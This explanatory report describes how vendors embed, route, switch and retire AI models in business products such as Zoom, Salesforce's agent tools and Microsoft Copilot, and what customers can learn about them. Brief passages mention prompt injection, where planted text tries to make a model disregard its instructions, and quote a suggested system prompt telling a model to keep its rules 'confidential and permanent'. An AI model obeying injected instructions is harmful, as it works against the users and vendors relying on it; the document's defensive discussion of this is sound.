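# AI models embedded in business software that customers cannot inspect or evaluate

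## What does it mean for a software vendor to embed a model?

An embedded model is an AI model built into a software product that customers can use only through that product. Companies rent much of their software over the internet. This software runs on the vendor's machines, and the vendor can change it for every customer at once. When the vendor adds a model, customers mostly notice a new button or column. For example, a meeting tool offers a summary, a customer-service console suggests a reply, or a hospital's record system shows a risk score beside each patient's name.

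The model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds them can run, study and alter the model.

Embedding a model in business software involves four parties. The vendor sells the finished product. The customer is the organisation that buys it, and the customer's employees are its users. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model or serves it to vendors. The affected person is someone the output is about or is used on, such as a job applicant, a patient, or a colleague whose passing remark is recorded as a promise in a meeting summary. One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, sells office software with models inside it and also sells other vendors access to OpenAI's models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen,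 Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among about 9,700 organisations from public documents and describes the result as a network, because the same firm can be a supplier in one relationship and a buyer in the next.

### From the click to the summary

When an employee clicks "summarise this meeting" in Zoom's video-meeting software, some of the work is already done. Zoom's *Diagrams and Data Flows* describes how live audio first goes to a speech-recognition service, which turns it into text for the AI features to use. A misheard name or a dropped "not" can therefore spoil the summary before the text reaches a language model. The vendor runs this step, but the customer's administrator decides whether the product keeps a transcript. According to Zoom's *Models, Processing, Storage, and Usage*, a customer that switches transcripts off still gets summaries, but Zoom discards the underlying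 text once the summary exists, and nobody can regenerate the summary later. This is good for privacy, but it leaves nothing to check the summary against unless someone recorded the meeting separately.

The vendor's server now assembles a prompt, the text that a language model receives and responds to. The prompt contains the user's request, which is often a small part of it, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply to every request and take precedence over what the user types. Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot, runs under such instructions. A sample line that Microsoft provides bans content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm.

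*Follow the Prompt Journey*, a training page from the customer-relations software company Salesforce, gives a fuller example. Jessica, a fictional employee of a credit card company, chats with the company's clients while the software suggests replies to her. The template behind each suggestion gives the model the role of a company agent, fills in the client's name, address and years as a customer, and includes the instruction "you must not offer any specific suggestions or solutions". Jessica cannot see the template, so if the suggested replies seem evasive, she cannot tell whether the model is weak or following its instructions.

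The vendor usually writes these instructions, though some products let a customer's administrators add their own. The vendor may not see the whole text either. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack in which the model provider's instructions rank first, the vendor's second and the user's last. Each party can add instructions without seeing what the others added.

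The next step is retrieval. A plain summary may need only the meeting's own text, but if the user asks how the decisions compare with last month's, the vendor's software has to search stored notes, emails and documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. The customer has the most control over this step because it owns the documents and sets the permissions. Microsoft limits Copilot's search in its office products to what the signed-in user can already open. The vendor still controls the search method, and therefore which passages the model receives. Some vendors also remove personal details at this point. Salesforce can replace names and card numbers with placeholders before the text leaves its systems, although it has disabled this masking for agents, the AI products that carry out tasks more independently.

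A router in the vendor's software then picks the model that will answer. It may choose among the vendor's own models and those of several providers. A customer can sometimes limit the options, but the vendor chooses the model for each request and can change which models the router picks from.

If the vendor uses an outside provider, it sends the assembled prompt to that provider's computers, where the model generates the summary. The provider controls the weights and the machines, and it briefly holds everything in the prompt. But it knows little about the setting, such as whether the summary will end up in a wiki or a disciplinary file, and it may not be able to review the exchange later. Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* describes an agreement under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor responses, and Salesforce monitors for abuse in OpenAI's place. Customers have good reason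 to want such an agreement, but a side effect is that the vendor holds the evidence of how the model behaved in the product.

The generated text then returns to the vendor, which checks it before the user sees it. Salesforce's software scores it for toxic language in five categories, combines the results into an overall score between 0 and 1, and puts the real names back. Microsoft runs content classifiers along with security, compliance and privacy checks. The text the user reads may therefore differ from what the model wrote. Salesforce logs the prompt, the unfiltered response and the scores. Jessica gets the finished reply, which she can accept, edit or ignore. Her client, the affected person in this example, gets the message she sends.

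### Models that predict

A risk score in a hospital record involves fewer steps. The product reads fields from the patient's file (age, blood pressure, laboratory results), and a model turns them into a number, such as an estimated chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day. If the number passes a threshold, the product alerts a nurse. Unlike the meeting summariser's generative model, this model is predictive and has no system prompt to hide. But the hospital may not know which fields affect the score and by how much, which patients the training data came from, or exactly what the developers trained the model to predict.

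The two kinds also differ in how people can tell whether they work. Microsoft says that for many AI systems, performance means how often the output is correct, but two people can disagree about how useful the same output from Copilot, its office assistant, is. A hospital can check a model's predictions by counting which patients later deteriorated, although treatment given after an alert makes the count less reliable. No later event shows whether a meeting summary was fair to what people said, so someone has to check it against the meeting itself.

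Products increasingly combine predictive and generative models. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company's mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. The software retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a predictive service classifies the case as a crisis, and a generative model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employer ends up with a formal report on file, even though every component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

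### Four kinds of missing access

A customer who says it cannot see inside a product could mean several things. It may not know the model's identity (its name, version and maker). It may have no access to the model's weights. It may be unable to see the vendor's configuration (the instructions, retrieval, filters and settings around the model). Or it may lack the means or permission to evaluate the system as deployed, which is the model and its configuration together, as the customer's users encounter it. A customer can have any of these problems without the others.

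A customer may be able to identify an embedded model without knowing how the vendor has instructed it. Microsoft, for example, gives business customers an audit log of Copilot use. The common properties it lists for that log include the model's name, version and publisher, the plug-ins used and the files Copilot opened. The list has no field for Microsoft's instructions to the model.

A study by Neumann and colleagues suggests that the missing part matters, because the same model behaved differently depending on where it received information. They gave six commercial models the same demographic details, drawn from a set of 50 descriptors, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. In one experiment the models described demographic groups, and in the other they ranked groups in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six models wrote more biased descriptions, as measured by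 sentiment, when the details were in the system prompt, and the gap between the two placements was wider for larger models. The rankings could also stray further from the baseline. The researchers used their own test prompts rather than a vendor's real instructions, so the size of the effect in a commercial product is unknown.

Customers cannot rely on a product to disclose its instructions when asked. Neumann and colleagues cite a system prompt that Microsoft's model-hosting service suggested to vendors, which tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

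Access to weights is the rarest of the four for leading commercial models. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the buyer sends and receives text but cannot inspect or modify the model's internal states. Some vendors build on open-weight models, which anyone may download. A customer could run the same model on its own machines and still know little about the product because, as Neumann and Singh argue, everything around an open model can remain a black box. Even with the weights, a customer without specialists, such as a housing association, would learn little about the meeting summaries its software produces.

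Evaluation differs from the other three kinds of access because in principle it needs none of them. A customer who knows nothing about the model could run recordings of fifty old meetings through the product and have staff grade the summaries. This would require the recordings, staff time, a test account and a contract that allows testing. Evaluation is probably the most valuable of the four to an ordinary customer, since it tests the output of the whole system, which is what reaches the affected person. It is less useful for explaining a failure, where knowing the configuration helps, and for showing whether an old result still applies, where knowing the model's identity helps.

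### The accountability horizon

Some of this ignorance comes from the structure of the supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor in such a chain cannot see. An actor generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but it often knows nothing about the chain beyond that. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. A student whose face the software fails to recognise can complain to the university, which can complain to the vendor, which can complain to Amazon, the only party able to retrain the model.

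A model provider cannot foresee every use that vendors and their customers will find for its model, and the customer, who knows the use well, knows almost nothing about how the provider trained it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single actor knows enough about both ends to assess the risks reliably, and that laws that rely on risk assessment are arguably a poor fit. That seems too strong for some risks. Without knowing anything about the training data, a hospital can measure how often summaries include a made-up diagnosis. Their argument is much harder to dispute for rare failures, or for failures that affect groups too small to show up in one hospital's sample.

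Customers can also see a little further up the supply chain than they could in 2023. Zoom publishes the names of its main model providers and of companies that supply single features such as web search or synthetic voices, so its customers can see to the second step, though only as a list of names. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of risks may fail to reach the organisation at the end of the chain: suppliers keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when one supplier's technology meets another's. More disclosure would solve only the first problem, because in the other two cases nobody yet has the knowledge to disclose.

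### Why vendors hide the machinery

Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping most of this out of view, in large part because it makes the product simpler to use. A ten-person clinic does not want to compare language models, and might choose badly if it had to. Cen and colleagues note that supply chains arise because specialisation is efficient, and choosing models is a speciality. Zoom presents its routing in similar terms, saying that each task goes to a suitable model while the user deals with one consistent product.

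Security is another reason to keep the instructions private. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that tries to make the model disregard its instructions, and Salesforce adds defensive instructions to its templates to guard against this. Publishing the exact wording would let attackers practice against it. This is a good argument against posting the instructions on a website, but a weaker one against showing them to a customer's security staff under a confidentiality agreement.

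La Malfa and colleagues observe that companies also keep their models closed to protect intellectual property and the advantage it brings. The same reason applies to a vendor's instructions and retrieval methods, perhaps more strongly, because two vendors who rent the same model have little else to set their products apart. It is a weak reason to hide the model's name, since Microsoft publishes the names of some of the models behind its office assistant, including Claude Opus 4.5, without apparent harm. It is also a weak reason to forbid customers to test, because a test yields only the kind of output the customer already pays for. A vendor might reasonably cap the volume, because a rival could use outputs in bulk to train a copy.

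The last argument is that the product improves without any work by the customer. The vendor can switch thousands of customers to a better model when one appears, or send their requests elsewhere when a provider's service fails. Many customers would choose this if asked. But a customer who spent a week in March grading meeting summaries may be using a different system by June, even though the button looks the same.

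## How do vendors choose, route and replace the models?

Microsoft changed the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, several times within a year. Copilot relied on OpenAI's models until September 2025, when Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to two features. In May 2026 Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. In July Microsoft made OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and two other parts of Copilot. The same week, news outlets reported that Microsoft was moving some features to models it had trained itself.

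Outsiders disagree on which model answers first. In *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the analyst David Berry wrote that Claude did not replace the default OpenAI models. He kept that statement in a June update, a month after the change that IDM reported. Microsoft told European customers in a notice that Claude would be "available by default", which could mean that Claude answers first or only that users can pick it.

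### What drives the choice

Salesforce's *Supported Models* advises customers who pick their own model to weigh capabilities, cost, quality and speed. It says quality is hard to measure and suggests starting with Arena.ai, a public site where people score models' answers. Vendors that choose a model for all their customers weigh the same factors, as well as where the data goes and which suppliers they want to depend on.

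Microsoft brought Claude into Copilot to improve its quality. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an account of the decision from The Information, a technology news site. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, the executive who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he says was "heresy" at the time. Vendors can act quickly to improve quality. Anthropic's *Zoom AI Companion boosts user engagement and satisfaction with Claude* reports that Zoom put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into its product within two weeks of the model's release, and that adding Claude made meeting summaries 14% more accurate. That figure comes from Zoom's internal testing and appears in Anthropic's marketing, so it shows that Zoom tests models before switching, but not how much any particular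 customer gained.

Smaller models are often cheaper to run. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft sends selected tasks to its in-house MAI models when cost or data location makes them the better choice, though OpenAI and Anthropic still handle most of Copilot's traffic. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the change also affects GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Microsoft has also tested its own transcription model in Teams, its meeting software, so the model that transcribes a meeting can change as well as the one that writes the summary.

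Speed matters a great deal in steps that users never see. Before answering a message, a Salesforce agent often has to choose which of several specialised subagents should handle it. Salesforce built EinsteinHyperClassifier, a model that can do little besides this sorting, and describes it as much faster than other language models and more accurate at the task.

Data location can determine which model a vendor uses before anyone compares quality. Many European organisations want their data processed in Europe, and a vendor may have only some of its models running there.

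Commercial ties also affect the choice of model, as Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic show. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Berry gives reducing dependence on OpenAI as one reason for adding Claude. Stan credits a 2025 renegotiation with freeing Microsoft to build competing models. Anthropic is both a supplier and a rival. According to IDM, Microsoft worked closely with Anthropic to build Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks across office programs and competes with Anthropic's own Claude Cowork. A vendor in this position may change models for good business reasons unrelated to how well they summarise meetings. The customer sees only the new output and cannot tell whether the vendor switched to improve it or to save money.

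### How routing works

Zoom published an early routing design when its outside models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Zoom first sent each task to a cheaper model suited to that task. A program called the Z-Scorer then checked whether the result was good enough. If it wasn't, a more advanced model improved it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cheap model costs 1 unit per request, the strong one costs 20, and the scorer passes one request in ten to the strong model. Ignoring the cost of scoring, the average request costs 1 + (0.1 × 20) = 3 units, which is 15% of the cost of using the strong model every time.

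The scorer is the weak point. If the cheap model spoils 20 summaries in 100 and the scorer flags 15 of them, five bad summaries reach users even though a better model was available. These five may well be the worst kind, fluent but wrong, because clumsy summaries are easier to catch. The vendor also sets the passing score, and a lower one saves money by sending less work to the strong model. The customer sees neither a summary's score nor the score it needed to pass.

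On its own quality scale, Zoom rated its combined approach at 99% and GPT-3.5 Turbo alone at 93%. For meeting summaries in 32 languages other than English, it claimed 97% of the quality of GPT-4-32k, then a leading model, at less than 6% of the cost. If GPT-4-32k was the stronger model in that test, and each call to it cost about the same, Zoom must have sent it fewer than 6% of requests. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison because Zoom used its own meetings and scoring method. Zoom credited this design with letting it include the assistant in paid plans at no extra charge.

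Zoom says in its current documentation that its router also spreads work across providers at busy times. Two employees who ask the same question at different times could therefore get answers from different companies' models.

Microsoft added automatic routing to Copilot in September 2026, along with new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, by the technology blogger rquickenden (2026), explains that either the user or Copilot can now pick the model. One task may also involve several models. For example, Microsoft says that Researcher, a Copilot agent, can write a report with one model and then use another to improve its completeness and structure. If such a report contains an invented figure, either model may have introduced it.

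### Microsoft: the default decides

Microsoft lets a customer's software administrators refuse some outside model providers. If they do nothing, Microsoft's default applies, and that default changed repeatedly in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Customers affected | What happens if administrators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Most commercial customers outside the EU, EFTA and the UK | Anthropic's models come on |
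| 4 May | Customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK | Anthropic's models come on in Excel and PowerPoint |
| 24 July | Commercial customers under one of two Microsoft notices | Models that OpenAI runs on its own machines come on |
| 9 December | Customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK | Anthropic's models come on throughout Copilot |

(EFTA, the European Free Trade Association, consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.)

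Before the January change, Anthropic offered its models to Copilot customers under its own terms, and administrators had to opt in. It then became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' personal data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. With those terms in place, Microsoft turned the models on by default for most customers. It gave administrators a switch on 8 December 2025, so they had 30 days, including the Christmas holidays, to decide whether to allow the models.

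Microsoft left Claude off in Europe because Anthropic's processing fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Four months later it turned Claude on there in two programs. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the notice, which introduced a separate setting that came on even if a customer's main Anthropic switch was off. Microsoft promised to store no customer data outside the boundary, but the processing still took place outside it. An administrator who had seen in January that the main switch was off could easily have missed the new setting.

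Copilot already used OpenAI's models before the July change, but Microsoft ran them on Azure, its own cloud service, and OpenAI handled no customer data. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), dated 9 July, announced that OpenAI would also serve models from its own infrastructure, beginning with GPT-5.6. The setting for this would be off at first and turn on automatically on 24 July, 15 days after the announcement, unless an administrator chose "No users".

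A second Microsoft notice said the same setting stays off until an administrator turns it on. In *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor*, Jain (2026), who writes for a company that sells tools for tracking Microsoft's changes, attributes the difference to Microsoft sending different notices to different groups of customers. Jain warns that an administrator who relies on advice written for another group could have the models running without knowing it. The assistant looks the same to employees whether or not it uses the OpenAI-run service. Jain also reports that this service comes with no commitment to process data within a single country and lacks certification under several standards used in health care, card payments and US government work.

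Microsoft's December change to the default setting for Claude in Copilot is due within days. On 5 November 2026, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that processing for European customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year, and described the setting as off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) advised administrators to review the setting before 9 December, when Microsoft would turn Claude on for anyone who had not chosen. Moving the data removes the original reason for leaving Claude off in the EU, but not in the UK, which lies outside the boundary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Claude comes on there the same day and that Anthropic processes the data in the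 United States.

Microsoft will keep most settings that administrators have already chosen, with one exception. According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, it is retiring the option to allow Claude only in the office programs, and customers on that option will move to "All users", the widest setting, unless an administrator changes it. The most advanced Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, stay off everywhere because Anthropic keeps data from them, mostly for up to 30 days.

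A fair argument for turning models on by default is that many organisations never open the settings page, and would stay on older models indefinitely if every new one needed their consent. But the same inattention makes a customer's silence weak evidence of agreement. A bank with staff who read Microsoft's notices can refuse in time, while a charity whose office manager also looks after the computers probably finds out after the model is on, if at all.

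### Salesforce and Zoom: a default without a fixed model

Salesforce's default setting for its agents does not commit the company to any particular model. As of September 2026, Salesforce described the default as a "managed mix of trusted models" that included GPT-4o, and said it tunes the mix for accuracy, trust and performance. Customers therefore know one of the models, but not the others, the proportions or which model handles which tasks. GPT-4o was also old by then. Glean, which sells workplace search and an AI assistant, set 30 September 2026 as its last retirement date for the model. Keeping an old model may be sensible if prompts tuned to it still work well, so GPT-4o's age alone does not show that Salesforce's customers got worse answers.

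Salesforce also offers a default that runs on Amazon's cloud, for which it names a single model, Claude Sonnet 4. But lower on the same page, it lists Claude Sonnet 4 among the retired models whose requests now go to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Salesforce may have forgotten to update the first statement, or the agents may have a separate arrangement. Customers can't tell from the page which model they are using.

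Zoom says it can change the models in its standard service "at any time" to improve the service or deal with faults and outages, and that maintenance of the models it hosts itself may alter their capabilities and responses. Outages are the strongest reason to allow such changes, since a meeting summary from a second-choice model is better than none. Improving the service is a much broader reason, which covers almost any switch a vendor would want to make.

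Zoom offers two more restrictive arrangements. In the first, Zoom-Hosted Models Plus, Zoom runs outside companies' models on Amazon's cloud, so those companies never receive the data. Zoom warns that the versions or configurations may differ from the standard ones and that some features may be missing. The second, Zoom-Hosted Models Only, uses no outside providers, and Zoom warns that the quality of responses may differ significantly. Customers whose accounts Zoom hosts in the EU or Australia get the first arrangement unless they choose the second. An American company and its German subsidiary could therefore use the same feature and get summaries from different models. Customers unsure which arrangement they have must ask Zoom's support staff.

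### What happens when a model retires

Model providers retire old models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date, requests to the model fail. A vendor whose product uses the model has to decide what its customers will see on that day.

Salesforce announces model retirements in monthly release notes and advises customers to test the replacement. After the shutdown date, it redirects any remaining requests to another model. For example, it redirects requests for GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and requests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shop that misses the announcement can therefore keep sending customer-service replies, but it may not notice that the model has changed, because nothing stops working and its settings may still name GPT-4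 while GPT-4o writes the replies.

Glean's Assistant can stop working when its model is retired, if the customer reaches that model through its own account with a provider. Glean's *Model deprecation* promises these customers an email to all administrators 60 days before the retirement and a reminder 45 days later. If nobody has picked a new model by the retirement date, the Assistant returns errors until someone does. (Another line on the page describes existing deployments as moving automatically to a replacement, which seems to conflict with this.) Returning errors leaves the choice of model with the customer and prevents a switch to an untested replacement, but employees may lose the tool on a working day.

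A stopped product also does not help the customer judge whether the replacement model is any good. An administrator facing a queue of complaints will probably pick the recommended model. Glean does not apply this rule to customers who use Glean's own key to the models. They get whatever current model Glean chooses. For agents, Glean emails a list of the agents and steps affected, recommends a substitute, and makes the switch itself if nobody acts.

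That treatment of agents looks like the best of the three for most work, because the customer gets a specific warning and the product still runs. Stopping makes more sense where an organisation has approved a tool based on tests with a particular model, as a hospital might for summaries of patients' notes. A replacement model the hospital hasn't tested could do more harm than a day without summaries.

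### Sixty-one days

A vendor may have only about two months to replace a model that is being retired. Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November, 61 days later. It promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic emails the developers who use the model through its own service, which in business software usually means the vendor. If the vendor spends the first 30 days testing the replacement and adjusting its instructions before telling a customer, the customer has 31 days left.

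*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that knowing when a model will disappear does not tell a buyer whether its successor works on the buyer's tasks. To find out, the buyer needs a set of test cases ready to run and access to both models at once, which a contract may not provide. In this case, Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the successor, which it promises to keep until at least 28 September 2027. Those promises generally seem to run for a year from release, so the model was probably two days old when the notice went out.

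Switching to a new model can also involve more than changing the model's name in the code. Some vendors make answers more consistent by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Newer Claude models reject requests that change temperature from its default value, and Anthropic advises developers to use written instructions instead. A vendor that relied on the setting would have to rewrite and retest its prompts, and the customer might notice only that summaries of similar meetings had become less alike.

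A provider's retirement date sets a deadline for replacing a model, but vendors often drop the model well before then. Glean dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 April 2026, five months before Anthropic gave notice. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned company behind GitHub Copilot, announced on 31 July that it would drop the model on 1 September. It removed Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most customers on the same day, although Anthropic had committed to serving that model until at least February 2027. The vendors made these decisions themselves, so a customer who tracked only Anthropic's retirement dates would have missed them.

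A vendor can sometimes keep a model longer by renting it from a hosting service instead of the model's developer. Salesforce runs its Claude models on Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, which sets its own retirement dates, so a customer cannot work out from Anthropic's dates when a Claude model will leave Salesforce. Other vendors let a model's retirement break their customers' workflows. Make, which sells software for linking other programs into automatic workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

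### What customers can choose, and what it costs

Microsoft lets administrators allow or refuse outside model providers for everyone or for particular groups of employees. Administrators cannot choose between a provider's individual models, except that the advanced Claude models have their own setting. Microsoft warns that refusing Anthropic or OpenAI can remove features, so an organisation that objects to where its data would go may have to give up tools that its staff already use. Choosing "No users" for OpenAI stops the models that OpenAI runs on its own machines, but Copilot still uses OpenAI's models on Azure. Because these settings apply to outside companies, they also give customers no evident say when Microsoft moves a feature to its own MAI models.

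Model menus let employees choose which model to use. Copilot's menu gained GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026, less than two weeks after the previous additions (Office Watch, *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot*, 2026). A menu shows users which model they have asked for, and an employee who dislikes one model's spreadsheets can try another's. But it makes consistency harder for the organisation. If five analysts in one team use three models, the organisation will learn little about the team's work as a whole by testing only one of them. Switching models also doesn't change the vendor's instructions or search methods.

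Salesforce gives the people who build agents finer control. Its *Configure Models in Agent Script* explains how to set one model for the whole organisation, another for a particular agent and a third for one of its subagents, with the most specific setting taking priority. A hotel could use a cheap model for general questions and a stronger one for reservations. Salesforce warns that some of the models it supports may not suit a given agent or its tools, and tells customers to test thoroughly before they deploy. A customer that overrides the default loses Salesforce's tuning, has to do its own testing, and can use its chosen model only until that model is retired.

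Customers get the most control by bringing their own model. A Salesforce customer can connect a model from its own account with OpenAI, Google or another provider, or one it developed in-house, and use it in prompt templates and custom actions. Salesforce charges 30% fewer of its usage units for these requests, but the customer has to obtain and pay for the model separately. The requests still pass through Salesforce's software, including its filters. Turning on masking of personal details limits every model, whoever supplies it, to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per request, even if the model could handle far more, so long case files may not fit.

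A customer that brings its own model knows which one it is using and can choose when to replace it, within the provider's deadline. It also takes on work the vendor would otherwise do, including watching for retirement notices. With Glean's Assistant, if the warning emails go to an administrator who has left the company, the company may not learn of the problem until every employee sees an error message.

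## What do vendors tell customers about the models?

A customer whose vendor chooses the model can still collect several documents about it. Some are public, such as the vendor's list of subprocessors and the model provider's technical report. Others, such as a security auditor's report, usually require a confidentiality agreement. A housing association that wanted to know whether to trust its AI meeting summaries could read all these documents in a week or so. It would learn where its recordings go, who can see them and how the vendor manages risk, but probably not how often the summaries are wrong.

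### Which companies handle the data

A subprocessor list names the outside companies that handle customers' personal data for the vendor, usually with each company's task and location. Vendors publish these lists largely because of European data protection law. A model provider that receives customers' prompts should appear on the list. But an entry for OpenAI covers every model OpenAI serves, so the vendor can switch between them without editing the list.

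A company that built a model but never receives the data does not belong on the list. If a vendor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers, the customer may see only the name of a cloud company it already knew about.

Some vendors explain their AI features more fully. Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* describes the assistant feature by feature. For meeting summaries, it lists the inputs as the transcript, chat messages and text from shared screens, and the processing location as the United States for OpenAI and the United States or the EU for Anthropic. Outside providers may keep content for up to 30 days to guard against misuse. An administrator could use this to tell an employee where a transcript goes, but not which model wrote a particular summary, because Zoom names models only as examples, such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4.

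Vendors can be more specific. GitHub lists the models in its programming assistant by version, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, and states who hosts them. It also lists Raptor mini and Goldeneye under the heading "OpenAI models fine-tuned by Microsoft" (fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose). Customers can tell from the heading that both are based on OpenAI models, but not which ones.

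It is unclear how many vendors leave model providers off their lists altogether. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, tracked AI use in 2,400 business systems. Lovett (2026) reports in the company's press release, *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026*, that 63.6% of AI vendors "may not be disclosing" subprocessors, but the same release later gives the share as 6%, perhaps because a typing error removed the first digits. Lovett does not explain how DataGrail established that a vendor had a subprocessor to disclose, and a vendor that runs only its own models may have none. DataGrail also sells a tool for finding undeclared software, so it benefits from a high figure. At most, the count suggests that some lists are incomplete.

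### What the model provider publishes

A customer that knows the model's name can look up its model card, in which the provider describes how it built the model, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. A system card is similar but usually longer, and may also cover the safeguards around the model. Providers can be candid in these documents. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which says that an early version was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and went on to repeat them.

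The main limitation for a customer is that the provider tests the model without the vendor's configuration, so the provider's figure for how often the model invents facts may not be accurate for the customer's meeting summaries.

Model developers also leave a lot undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which supply models to many vendors, were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

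Part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had not scored before, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so a vendor can evidently disclose a good deal about its models and still sell them.

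Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people start using the models. They published plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task, so vendors that choose a model by its published scores may be misled, and so may their customers. Vendors cannot pass on information that developers have not given them, though they may learn more through private contracts than developers publish.

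### Audit reports and certificates

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's examination of the controls that protect customers' data at a service company. It always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year. A Type 2 report can show whether the vendor promptly removes access from employees who leave, and describe the cases in which it didn't.

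Processing integrity is closest to the housing association's question, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the auditor tests the vendor's controls and does not grade a sample of summaries. The vendor may also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report, and then the customer needs a second report from the model provider.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, a vendor has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor could decide to tolerate invented action items in 5% of meeting summaries, measure the rate every month, document its response when the rate reaches 8%, and meet the standard with summaries that a hospital would refuse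 to use. The rate would not appear on the certificate. Still, a vendor that measures errors is more likely to notice them than one that doesn't, and a customer who sees the certificate knows to ask for the risk assessment and the monthly figures.

Customers also need to check which parts of a product an assurance covers. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, Microsoft's "audit and compliance requirements" did not apply to Claude in Copilot before Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor. Microsoft's compliance commitments therefore did not cover an employee's use of Claude, even when the employee selected it from the menu in Copilot.

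### What makers of business agents publish about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were business products, including Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Glean's agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent. They read public documents and tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. A second researcher checked each entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

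Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. For the business agents, the researchers found nothing public for 69 of 104 entries on these items (eight per agent), or 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers found outside testing for three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex), all made by companies that train their own models. Yet all but five of the 30 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001.

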